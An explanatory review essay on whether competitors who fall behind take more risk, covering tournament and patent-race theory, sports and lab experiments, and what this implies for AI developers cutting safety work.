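# Do competitors who fall behind take more risk? Evidence from tournaments, funds, sports, research races and failing firms, and what it says about AI developers

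## Why being behind can make a gamble attractive

A tournament is a contest that rewards competitors for their rank rather than their absolute performance. The founding economics paper on tournaments, Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), showed that paying workers by rank can produce the same efficient result as paying them for output, provided they do not mind risk. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, also describe competition among mutual funds for investors' money, companies for patents and athletes for medals as tournaments.

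Many people believe that whoever is behind in a contest takes more risk, as when a losing football team throws long passes in the last minutes. People now apply this belief to AI companies, worrying that a developer behind the frontier (the level of the most capable AI models at a given time) will skip safety work to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), writing as head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. That warning covers every company in the race, so the narrower claim about trailing developers needs its own argument.

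In a winner-take-all tournament, first place receives all or nearly all of the reward. Suppose the winner gets 100 and everyone else gets nothing. A competitor's position partway through is its interim rank. The leader is ahead at that point, and trailing competitors are behind. A trailing competitor that gains enough ground collects 100. If it loses ground instead, it gets nothing, which is what it was probably going to get anyway. Economists call this a convex payoff, meaning the reward rises more for doing well than it falls for doing badly. Few real contests are this extreme, but Genakos and Pagliero describe international weightlifting as fairly close, since sponsors deal mainly with medal winners and gold medallists get most of the fame.

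In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) models a research race in which a firm well ahead would lose more if a rival caught up than it would gain by extending its lead. Cabral writes that "things can only get better" for the firm behind.

Variance measures how widely the possible results of a choice spread around their average. Its square root, the standard deviation, expresses that spread in the same units as the results. Risk-shifting means taking more or less risk in response to one's position. In corporate finance, it also means moving risk from a firm's owners to its creditors. A fund manager who buys more volatile shares after a bad spring is shifting risk in the general sense, while a nearly bankrupt firm that gambles with its lenders' money is shifting risk in both senses.

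### A ten-point deficit

Take a leader who is 10 points ahead. Each side's remaining gain follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the two gains are independent. Write g for the trailing side's average deficit at the finish, and σ₁ and σ₂ for the two standard deviations. Then:

chance that the trailing side wins = Φ( −g / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed (bell-curve) variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. The square root is the standard deviation of the final margin between the sides. Here it is √50, about 7.1, so the deficit is 1.41 standard deviations and the trailing side wins about 8% of the time. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) uses the same formula to choose plays in basketball and American football.

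| Trailing side's choice | Average final margin | Combined standard deviation | Chance of winning | Chance of losing by more than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | −10 | 7.1 | 8% | 8% |
| Raise own standard deviation to 20 | −10 | 20.6 | 31% | 31% |
| The same, at a cost of 3 points on average | −13 | 20.6 | 26% | 37% |

The gamble roughly quadruples the trailing side's chance of winning. It also makes heavy defeats common, but in a winner-take-all contest a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Even if the gamble lost the trailing side points on average, it would still beat ordinary play until that average loss reached about 19 points. A leader who made the 20-point bet would cut its own chance of winning from 92% to 69%. If the two sides are level, extra variance changes nothing, since each wins half the time either way.

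### Three kinds of risk

Of the gambles in the table's last two rows, one is more variable than ordinary play but no worse on average. Skinner gives an example from basketball. A team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-pointers averages one point per shot with either, but the three-pointers have twice the variance. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson study a contest in which players control only the variance. Patient players play safe when well ahead and take risks when well behind. Bets like these need not be wasteful. If two laboratories try different methods with equal expected results, outsiders may welcome the variety.

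The other gamble is worse on average. Suppose the team makes only 30% of its three-pointers and faces a stronger opponent that makes 55% of its two-pointers. Switching to three-pointers lowers the team's expected score by a tenth and raises the variance of that score by 90%. Skinner calculates that the switch improves the team's chance of winning once it trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or roughly 8 points with 20 possessions left. The strategy most likely to win can therefore be one that loses by more on average. In the winner-take-all race modeled in *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023), the follower takes the risky move however low its average return, unless it is already so far behind that it quits.

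In all these cases the gambler bears its own losses, but some bets put most of the losses on others. Owners of a firm near bankruptcy can make such a bet, because creditors or the public bear most of what a long shot loses (economists call this gambling for resurrection). The AI case involves a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one competitor's conduct imposes on all of them and on outsiders. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each developer keeps the benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own part of the danger that its speed adds, and ignores losses to the public. A choice can therefore be terrible for everyone else even if the developer's own payoff is predictable and good on average.

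### Where safety cutting fits

Safety cutting means reducing tests, safeguards or precautions to move faster or spend less. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some safety testers now get far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a provision could let a company lower its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

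Cutting safety work may involve none, one or all of the three kinds of risk, so not all of it is gambling. If a company drops a test that duplicates another, it saves a week and endangers nobody. If it releases a barely tested model, it makes a bet whose outcome could vary widely, quite possibly a bad bet, and also puts its users at risk. Cuts that reliably save time but carry a small chance of disaster fall between these cases and are harder to classify.

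Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built a laboratory task around that trade. Paired participants played companies in a race. Each round, they chose either Safe development, which always moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which always moved them 1.5 steps. The more often players chose Unsafe, the greater their risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The setback could affect only players who won or tied, so a player who was likely to lose had little to fear from it.

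Being behind makes such a trade more attractive because the trailing side has less to lose. The argument from variance doesn't show this, because the gain in speed is certain. In the earlier example of a 10-point lead, one sure extra point raises either side's chance of winning by about two percentage points. If taking that point also carries a 5% chance of a disaster that forfeits the prize, the leader's chance drops from 92% to 89%, so it should decline. The trailing side's chance rises from 8% to just under 10%, so it should accept. The leader should refuse any disaster risk above about 2%, while the trailing side could accept up to about 23%.

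If a disaster with the same 5% chance of happening would destroy the prize for both sides, the trailing side's calculation doesn't change. But its gamble now lowers the leader's chance of winning by nearly seven percentage points while raising its own by less than two, and any harm to the public is in addition to that loss.

### What else a trailing competitor can do

Instead of gambling, a trailing competitor may work harder, if it has effort in reserve, or copy the leader, though copying is often a poor way to catch up. Cabral imagines two laboratories choosing between materials for a superconductor. If both choose the same one, both succeed or both fail, and the gap stays the same. Partial overlap also makes catching up less likely. In the 10-point example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sides' gains reduces the combined standard deviation from 7.1 to 5 and the trailing side's chance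 from 8% to about 2%. Cabral's laggard therefore tends to choose the less promising material when the two are nearly equal, while the leader would rather copy the laggard.

A competitor who is behind can also try to change the contest. Skinner points out that an underdog gains from a shorter game because the better team has less time to use its advantage. A company might move into a market where it is not behind, or lobby for rules that restrict the leader.

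A competitor that is far behind may instead reduce its effort or quit, which is called the discouragement effect. In Liu's model, the follower drops out once the gap passes a threshold, and the threshold is higher when the prize is large relative to the cost of staying in. This effect complicates any test of the claim that trailing competitors take more risk. A study that pools all of them may find no change in average risk, even though those within reach of the leader are gambling and those out of reach have stopped trying.

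### From falling behind to endangering others

For the claim about AI developers to be right, three things must hold together:

1. Being behind leads a developer to take more risk than it would take in front.
2. The risk takes the form of safety cutting, and not of, say, an unusual research bet.
3. The cutting raises the danger to others.

Studies of weightlifters or fund managers test only whether being behind leads people to take more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is closer to the AI case because its risky choice, Unsafe, is a simplified form of cutting corners on safety. Participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. But this pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, done after the data had supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. The risk also fell only on the participant who took it, so the experiment doesn't measure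 willingness to harm others.

Whether a trailing developer takes risks by cutting safety work depends on how much that work slows it down. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a model of two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both, treats the size of this trade-off between safety and speed as a separate factor from the rivals' relative knowledge. If safeguards take little time, dropping them does little to help a developer catch up. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so dropping safeguards may even put the developer further behind.

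A trailing developer that cuts corners may be responding to competition in general rather than to being behind. In the model behind the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, every firm, including the leaders, puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter, because being first carries enormous rewards. A fair test therefore has to compare developers at different distances from the frontier, or one developer before and after it fell behind.

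The danger to others probably depends on what the developer has built. Gan assumes that hazard rises with capability. If so, the same cut in safeguards does less harm at a company with weaker models. A close follower can still do damage indirectly. If its model roughly matches the leader's but has weaker safeguards, a leader whose framework refers to competitors' models has grounds to relax its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could set off many such reductions at once.

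## What tournament and race theory predicts

In economists' models of contests, trailing competitors take more risk only under certain conditions. Much depends on what the competitors can choose. In some models, they can choose only how much risk to take, while in others they can also choose how hard to work, which method to use and whether to stay in the contest.

### Choosing only the variance

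In the simplest models, neither of the two players can work harder or quit. Each chooses only how much its results vary, without changing its average result. Extra variance from either player makes the trailing player's deficit smaller relative to luck, which raises its chance of winning towards one half but never above it. The trailing player therefore wants as much variance as possible, and the leader wants as little as possible.

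The leader can't undo a rival's gamble by making a separate gamble of its own. In the earlier 10-point example, the trailing side's gamble left the leader with a 69% chance of winning. If the leader also raises its standard deviation to 20, on an unrelated bet, its chance falls further, to 64%. Making the same bet as the rival is another matter, because the two results then rise and fall together. Write ρ for the correlation between the two bets, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out alike. With σ₁ and σ₂ again as the two sides' standard deviations:

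standard deviation of the final margin = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If each side's result has a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.9, the gap between the results has a standard deviation of 8.9 and the leader wins 87% of the time. If ρ is 1, the leader can't lose. Against a rival that is certain to gamble, the leader does better by copying the gamble than by playing safe once ρ exceeds about 0.47.

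This gives the trailing side a reason to play safe. If it expects the leader to gamble, it has a 31% chance of winning by playing safe and a 13% chance by gambling too. But a leader that expects safe play will also play safe, and then the trailing side should gamble. The situation resembles matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, both choose unpredictably. At a correlation of 0.9, each side gambles about 56% of the time, and the trailing side wins about 21% of contests.

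In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) analyse a two-player contest of this kind for every possible degree of correlation and conclude that risk-taking depends crucially on the correlation and on the size of the lead. A trailing side may therefore sometimes play safe, even in the setting most favourable to the popular belief that competitors who fall behind take more risk.

In Cabral's superconductor race, two laboratories play a similar game repeatedly. Each round they choose between two research paths, and success moves a laboratory forward one step. If they choose different paths and each path works half the time, the gap widens in a quarter of rounds and narrows in another quarter. The leader wants to be on the same path as the laggard, and the laggard wants to be on a different one, so each laboratory chooses at random when the paths are equally promising.

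Now suppose one path works 50% of the time and the other 45%. If the leader takes the better path and the laggard takes the weaker one, the gap narrows in 22.5% of rounds and widens in 27.5%. The laggard gains a chance of catching up but falls further behind on average. Economists call a leader's tendency to pull further ahead "increasing dominance", and here it occurs even though the two laboratories spend the same amount.

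Cabral's result has limits. The basic proof applies only when the lead is large enough, and if one path is far better than the other, both laboratories take it. The number of competitors also matters. Cabral notes that the leader's best strategy in a two-boat sailing race is to match the moves of the boat behind, which keeps their results closely correlated. A leader can't do this with several boats that head in different directions.

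In a long contest, a player who gambles now can still play safe later. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studies a race without a fixed end and gives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In Cabral and Anderson's model, players earn income continuously, and the amount depends on how far ahead or behind they are. Because income has an upper and a lower limit, patient players play safe when they are far ahead and have little left to gain, and take risks when they are far behind and have little left to lose.

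When the two players are closer to level, Cabral and Anderson find a condition under which both take risks, and one of them soon becomes dominant. This can happen when a dominant firm earns more than two evenly matched firms earn together, so two level rivals may both gamble although neither is behind. It couldn't happen if one side's gain always equalled the other's loss, because any variance that helped one would hurt the other.

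### When effort matters too

Most competitors also decide how hard to work. When their risk-taking leaves the result largely to luck, extra effort does little to improve anyone's chances.

*Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players* (Kräkel, 2007) summarises a model by Hvide (2002) in which two identical players choose how much risk to take, observe each other's choices and then choose how hard to work. Each wins half the time whatever the risk, but more risk leads both to work less, so both choose the maximum risk. Kräkel likens the result to implicit collusion.

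Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, and e units of effort cost e²/2. Each player works until one more unit would cost as much as it adds in expected winnings. For evenly matched players, this happens at 100/(σ√(2π)) units, where σ is the standard deviation of the margin between them. At σ = 10, each exerts about 4 units at a cost of about 8, for an expected net gain of 42. At σ = 40, each exerts about 1 unit at a cost of 0.5, for an expected net gain of 49.5. The riskier contest leaves both players better off but gives the organiser only a quarter of the effort.

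In Kräkel and Sliwka's (2004) model, one player has a head start. The trailing player still improves its odds by taking more risk, but the effect on effort depends on the size of the lead. When the lead is small, more risk leads both players to reduce their effort. When the lead is large, both are already making little effort because the outcome is nearly settled, and more risk makes the outcome less certain, so both work harder. A player who is far behind may therefore choose not to take more risk, because it would then have to work much harder.

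In the 10-point example, too, the value of extra effort rises and then falls as the gamble gets bigger. One more point of effort raises either side's chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points when the combined standard deviation is 7.1, by 2.4 when it is 10, and by 1.7 when it is 20.6.

In Kräkel's own model, players differ in how much they value winning. Extra risk can raise the favourite's effort by more than the underdog's, in which case the underdog may maximise its chance of winning by choosing low risk. If the players can take unlimited risk, however, the underdog can do no better than to take it, because luck alone then decides the contest and neither player makes an effort. Under mean-variance preferences, a standard way of modelling risk aversion, the more risk-averse player therefore chooses maximum risk, because that player values winning less and so is the underdog.

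Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck give a simple example in *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*. A favourite and an underdog compete for a prize of 100. Each chooses either a high effort, which adds one point to its score, or a low effort, which adds nothing and costs nothing. One of them also chooses whether a random shock can move the result by up to 2 points either way (low risk) or up to 4 (high risk). A player who makes a high effort against one who doesn't wins 75% of the time under low risk and 62.5% under high risk, compared with 50% when their efforts are equal. High effort is therefore worth 25 under low risk and 12.5 under high risk, and a player chooses it only if it costs less than that.

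| Cost of effort (underdog, favourite) | Who works under low risk | Who works under high risk | Underdog's expected payoff, low → high risk | Favourite's expected payoff, low → high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 8 | Favourite | Favourite | 25 → 37.5 | 67 → 54.5 |
| 24, 22 | Both | Neither | 26 → 50 | 28 → 50 |
| 24, 8 | Both | Favourite | 26 → 37.5 | 42 → 54.5 |

When the costs are 60 and 8, risk changes only the odds of winning, so the favourite wants little risk and the underdog wants a lot. Kräkel and colleagues call this the likelihood effect. When the costs are 24 and 22, high risk leads both players to stop working, and both gain from the saving (the cost effect). When the costs are 24 and 8, high risk makes effort pointless for the underdog but not for the favourite. The favourite then has a reason to gamble, because doing so discourages its rival from working (the discouragement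 effect).

The underdog prefers high risk in every row, but not always because high risk improves its chance of winning. With costs of 24 and 8, high risk lowers that chance from 50% to 37.5%, and the underdog accepts this because it no longer has to spend 24 on effort. Someone watching a trailing competitor raise its risk would probably think it was trying to catch up, though in this case it is closer to giving up.

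In these examples only one player sets the risk. Kräkel and colleagues mention an earlier model by Kräkel in which both players do, and in some of its equilibria the favourite takes high risk and the underdog takes low risk. A company that doesn't realise it is behind may also not behave like an underdog. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) shows that players who overrate their own ability may take less risk than rational players, and may then work harder.

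### More rivals, more prizes

When two competitors are level, neither gains from raising its variance, but in a larger field with only one winner, a competitor can gain a lot. Suppose ten competitors start level, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each has a 10% chance of winning. If one raises its standard deviation to 20 and the others don't, its chance rises to about 36%. With a hundred competitors, the same move raises its chance from 1% to about 27%. An average result beats a single average rival half the time, but the best of 99 rivals gains about 12.5 points on average, and a competitor with a standard deviation of 5 seldom gains that much.

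Ostler (2013), in *Essays on Strategic Risk Taking Under Competition*, applies this reasoning to entrepreneurs. In Ostler's model, firms that neither like nor dislike risk still take a lot of it, and they take more as the number of entrants grows relative to the number of winners. Ostler calls this strategic risk, meaning risk that changes a firm's odds of beating its competitors, and distinguishes it from financial risk, which includes uncertainty about whether customers will want the product from anyone. On this account, a crowded market is enough to make entrepreneurs take large risks, even if they aren't behind and don't enjoy gambling.

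The leader of a large field may also have to gamble. If a competitor is 10 points ahead of 99 rivals, at least one of them will probably catch up. The leader wins about a third of the time if everyone plays normally, but about 45% of the time if it alone raises its standard deviation to 20. Interim rank can therefore be a poor guide to who should gamble. In some models of investment funds, the trailing managers all take the maximum risk anyway, so only the leaders adjust.

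Adding prizes weakens the incentive to take risk and eventually reverses it. If the top 50 of 100 evenly matched competitors receive equal prizes, extra variance makes almost no difference because an average result is about good enough. If 90 receive prizes, a competitor that raises its standard deviation from 5 to 20 cuts its chance of a prize from 90% to about 63%. Competitors who fear coming last therefore have good reason to be cautious.

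A sponsor can also use prizes to keep a trailing competitor in the race. In an extended version of Liu's model, a sponsor who wants a quick success should give everything to the winner only when the budget is small. With a larger budget, the sponsor should make the winner's and loser's prizes nearly equal, because the follower then has no reason to leave.

### Races a follower can abandon

A research race costs money for as long as it lasts, and a firm that is behind can quit to stop spending. In several early models, past research had no effect on the current chance of a discovery, so no firm could get ahead and all of them competed until one succeeded. In models where past research does count, a tiny head start can be enough to drive a rival out, which is known as preemption.

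*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows how a follower can be led to drop out at the start. Two firms do research at the same fixed rate, and each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. The patent would repay one firm's costs, but not both firms' costs if both kept going until the end. The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. After that it will never quit, so the follower will have to. The follower foresees this and drops out immediately.

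Discovery in this model is partly luck, and the follower's chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's. The follower drops out anyway because it can never become the favourite. Competition returns if the follower has some way to overtake. In one example from Fudenberg and colleagues, research has two stages, and a follower who is lucky early on can move ahead. In another, each firm learns about its rival's progress only after a delay, so the follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay approaches zero, preemption returns and the follower drops out. Between these extremes, the firms compete hard while they are close, and the one behind gives up when the gap becomes wide.

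Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds uncertainty about technical progress. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, report much the same for a two-stage patent race. A leader that works harder will tend to pull away, so differences in effort can also produce the increasing dominance that Cabral derived from the choice of research path.

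Theorists disagree about whether the leader will work harder than the laggard. In the theoretical part of *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), a larger head start reduces both competitors' later effort, but it reduces the leader's more. The average later bid is 0.5 when the two are level. With a head start of 0.5, it falls to 0.375 for the laggard and 0.125 for the leader, who needs less effort to win.

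In all these models, a firm controls only its effort or whether it stays in the race, so a firm that falls behind does less research rather than riskier research. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* adds a choice between two research paths that take the same effort on average but differ in risk. The leader still invests more, but the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that the classic models of preemption and discouragement also leave out the possibility that the research itself causes a disaster for everyone.

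### The Hail Mary pass

In Liu's model, named after the desperate long pass in American football, firms can gamble or quit. Two firms compete for a prize P, and each pays a running cost c. Safe work moves a firm forward one unit a year. Risky work moves it forward 1 + π units a year on average, with a standard deviation of σ over a year. Only the firm currently in front can win, which it does at a rate of λ a year, and a firm that quits can't return.

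A follower that stays in the race must gamble, even if the gamble is a bad one, because playing safe would be worse than quitting. If the follower played safe, the leader could do the same, and the gap would never change. The follower would then keep paying for a race it had no chance of winning.

To find the gap at which the follower quits, let φ = λP/c, which compares the leader's expected winnings per year with its costs, and let r be the yearly rate at which future money loses value. For a gamble that is no worse on average than safe work (π = 0), the follower quits at a gap of:

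k* = σ · arccosh(C) / √(2(r + λ)), where C = (φ + √(φ² + 8)) / 4

The function arccosh is 0 when C is 1 and rises slowly as C increases. Suppose λ is 0.45, so that a leader needs a little over two years on average to finish, r is 5% and σ is 1. If the prize is worth about 4.4 years of costs (φ = 2), the follower gives up once it is 0.83 years' work behind. If the prize is worth 22 years of costs (φ = 10), the follower stays in until it is 2.3 years' work behind. Halving σ halves both thresholds. As σ approaches zero, so does the threshold, and the model returns to preemption.

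Even if the risky move halves the follower's average speed (π = −0.5), it shortens the follower's stay by surprisingly little, with the two thresholds falling only to about 0.76 and 1.8 years. As λ increases, the threshold first rises and then falls, because a faster finish makes the race more profitable by bringing the prize sooner but also leaves less time to catch up.

The leader is more selective about taking risks. If the risky method is no faster on average than safe work, the leader never uses it. If it is much faster, both firms use it all the time because it is the better method. If it is only somewhat faster, the leader plays safe while it is slightly ahead and gambles when it is well ahead and the follower is close to quitting. It gambles then because a good result would drive the follower out, and it would probably still be in front after a bad one.

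Cabral and Anderson reach nearly the opposite conclusion about leaders. In their model, a leader plays safe when well ahead and may gamble when the race is close. Their result differs because they assume that players can't quit, so a leader can't drive anyone out, and that players can change only the variance of their progress, so a risky method is never faster on average.

Liu's prediction about the follower also depends on the follower having few options. In the model, both firms move at the same speed when they work safely, and neither can put in extra effort or copy the other's results. A real company a year behind might close the gap by hiring more people or learning from what the leader has published, so staying in the race doesn't show that it is gambling.

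### Sixty points behind

Even a hopeless competitor should gamble if doing so has no drawbacks, but a small drawback can make the gamble not worthwhile. Suppose the deficit in the running example is 60 points instead of 10. Ordinary play gives the trailing side practically no chance of winning. Raising its standard deviation to 20 gives it a chance of 0.18%, or about one in 550. If the prize is 100, the gamble is worth 0.18, so it isn't worth making if the resulting losses of money, effort or reputation exceed that amount. The same gamble was worth more than 23 when the deficit was 10 points.

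The benefit is greatest at a deficit of about 11 points, where the gamble adds 24 percentage points to the chance of winning. It adds 16 percentage points at a deficit of 20, and 7 at a deficit of 30. If gambling has a drawback, the competitors who gamble should therefore be those moderately behind, who need luck to win and are close enough for it to help.

How serious a deficit is depends on how much of the contest remains, because the typical swing from luck grows with the square root of the time left. If a side that is 10 points behind has an 8% chance of winning without gambling, it would have a 24% chance with four times as much play left. With 36 times as much play left, a deficit of 60 points would be no worse than the original deficit of 10.

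A penalty for losing badly also discourages gambling. For a competitor 10 points behind, the gamble adds as much to the chance of losing by more than 20 points as to the chance of winning. If the penalty for losing that badly were as large as the prize for winning, the gamble would bring no benefit. *Optimal Strategies in a Sequential Contest with Failures* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about contests in which a player can overreach and fail. Each player has a ratio of the loss from failing to the gain from winning. If the two players' ratios multiply to 1 or more, at least one player always folds rather than risk failure.

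The table sets out how each condition affects a trailing competitor. The figures come from the running example.

| Condition | Gambling is more attractive when | Gambling is less attractive when |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gap | The gap is moderate (at 11 points, the gamble adds 24 percentage points) | The sides are nearly level, or the gap is hopeless (at 60 points, it adds 0.2) |
| Time left | Too little remains for ordinary play to close the gap | Plenty remains, so ordinary play has a fair chance |
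| Average cost of the gamble | It costs less than about 1.9 times the deficit | It costs more (a side 2 points behind shouldn't give up more than about 4) |
| Number of rivals | Many compete for one prize, though the leader may then gamble too | There are few rivals, or most competitors win something |
| Correlation with the leader's results | The leader can't make the same bet | The leader can copy the bet closely (a correlation above about 0.47) |
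| Penalty for coming last | A heavy defeat costs no more than a narrow one | A heavy defeat costs as much as victory pays |

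## Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can put one player behind another, fix the prizes and record every risk each player takes. The stakes are small and most participants are students or online volunteers. But researchers can compare the choices people make when ahead or behind more directly than in most other settings.

### Underdogs and favourites

Nieken and Sliwka tested their theory of two-player contests in an experiment, and subjects mostly behaved as it predicted. In the theory, a player's best choice depends on the size of the lead and on how correlated the two players' bets are, so the result is evidence against the idea that players who are behind gamble regardless of the circumstances.

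Kräkel and colleagues used 720 students in Cologne to test the cost, likelihood and discouragement effects. After ten practice rounds, each student played five rounds against different opponents, sometimes as favourite and sometimes as underdog. The underdog was the player for whom extra effort cost more, so nobody had fallen behind through poor play. The instructions called the roles player A and player B. The winner of a round received 100 tokens, worth €10, and the computer picked one round at random for payment. Depending on the session, either the underdog or the favourite chose the level of risk before both chose their effort.

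| Cost of effort (underdog, favourite) | Underdogs choosing high risk | Favourites choosing high risk | Theoretical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 8 | 73% | 32% | Underdogs high, favourites low |
| 24, 8 | 59% | 33% | Both high |
| 24, 22 | 49% | 52% | Both high |

Underdogs chose high risk more than twice as often as favourites when the handicap was largest, but almost equally often when the players were nearly equal. Participants' self-reported willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices in either role.

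However, underdogs chose high risk least often in the nearly equal contest, where it should have helped them most. If both players had behaved as the theory predicts, high risk would have raised the underdog's expected payoff by 24 tokens in that contest and by only about 12 in each of the others. One likely reason is that to recognize the gain of 24, a player must foresee that high risk will lead both players to stop working, whereas it is obvious that a badly handicapped player needs luck. Kräkel and colleagues also suspect that many participants wanted to stay in control of the result. In the nearly equal contest, about 71% of those who chose low risk went on to choose high effort.

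In theory, favourites facing costs of 24 and 8 should have chosen high risk to discourage the underdog from working, but two-thirds of them didn't. They may have been right, because about half of the underdogs made no effort even when the risk was low, so low risk earns the favourite 54.5 tokens on average. High risk earns that much only if it stops every underdog from working, and less otherwise.

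Contestants take more risk in larger fields, sometimes even when the best strategy is to take none. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, found that people take more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants wins, as the theory predicts. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) set up tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of participants followed that strategy in the early rounds, and most took more risk as play went on. They tended to follow the previous round's winner. Participants took less risk when the experimenters stopped revealing the winner's choice or reduced the number of contestants. When shown only the winner's choice, participants didn't see the gambles that failed, and Eriksen and Kvaloy suggest that they relied on the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily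 examples come to mind.

### Working harder or giving up

In Klein and Schmutzler's experiment (*Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, 2021), 96 students in Zurich chose how much effort to make but not how much risk to take. Each of the 30 rounds had two periods. In each period, players chose an effort between 0 and 55, and the computer added a random number to produce their score. In one version, the player with the higher total over both periods won one prize of 300 points (30 Swiss francs). In another, each period had its own prize of 150 points, and scores reset to zero before the second period.

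In the basic model, the leader and the laggard make equal efforts in the second period, and both do less as the gap widens. In the single-prize version, laggards worked about 2 units less than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period. This difference is small, since the average second-period effort was about 33, but the averages hide a split among the laggards. About 24% of them made no effort and 23% made the maximum effort. Among the half who were further behind, around 40% gave up and just under 20% made the maximum effort. Among the half who were closer, fewer than 10% gave up and around 30% made the maximum effort. This tendency to give up when further behind is called the discouragement effect.

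In the two-prize version, the laggards put in about 6 more units of effort than comparable leaders. Their earlier defeat did not affect the second prize, so they had no financial reason to behave differently. Klein and Schmutzler call this a revenge effect.

Experiments on patent races have produced different results on who invests more. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, found only limited support for Harris and Vickers' theory. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't affect investment as predicted. A more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a pattern closer to the theory, with players who were level investing the most on average, then leaders, then followers. Players could also benefit from a rival's research, and they invested more after a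 round in which they had done so.

### Hold or roll

*Hold or roll* (2014) reports experiments on a race in which players take turns. A player can "hold", which secures the progress made during the turn and passes play to the rival, or "roll", which may bring more progress but risks a temporary setback.

In the dice game Pig, each roll of 2 to 6 adds that many points to the turn's total, but a 1 wipes out the total and ends the turn. At 20 points, the expected gain from another roll equals the expected loss. A player who wants the highest average score should therefore stop there, but one who is about to lose the game should keep rolling.

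In three experiments, players held more often than they should have. The bias shrank substantially when they had to decide in advance how long they would keep rolling. Deciding in advance doesn't change the odds, so miscalculation probably wasn't the whole problem. Players may have been reluctant to risk the progress they had just made. A trailing competitor with the same reluctance could take more risk than the leader but still less than it should.

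### An AI race with a private risk

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

In their race between imaginary companies, a player who chose Unsafe development moved 1.5 steps that round, and one who chose Safe moved 1. Each round also paid a small amount. Players received 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player received 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore paid 1.4 units more than Safe, whatever the rival chose.

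The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner or tied player could then lose everything in a setback. The risk of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

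The table gives a player's average earnings in units when both sides make the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Under the two higher caps, a pair earned the most if both players always chose Safe. But each player had an incentive to choose Unsafe once, because a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who never made one. In a nine-round race under the 60% cap, that move raised a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 103, with a setback risk of under 7%.

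Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps.

Unsafe choices rose to 64% under the 10% cap, which the researchers added later. The difference from each of the other groups is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, after correction for multiple comparisons). The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of participants under the 10% cap and 23% under the 60% cap.

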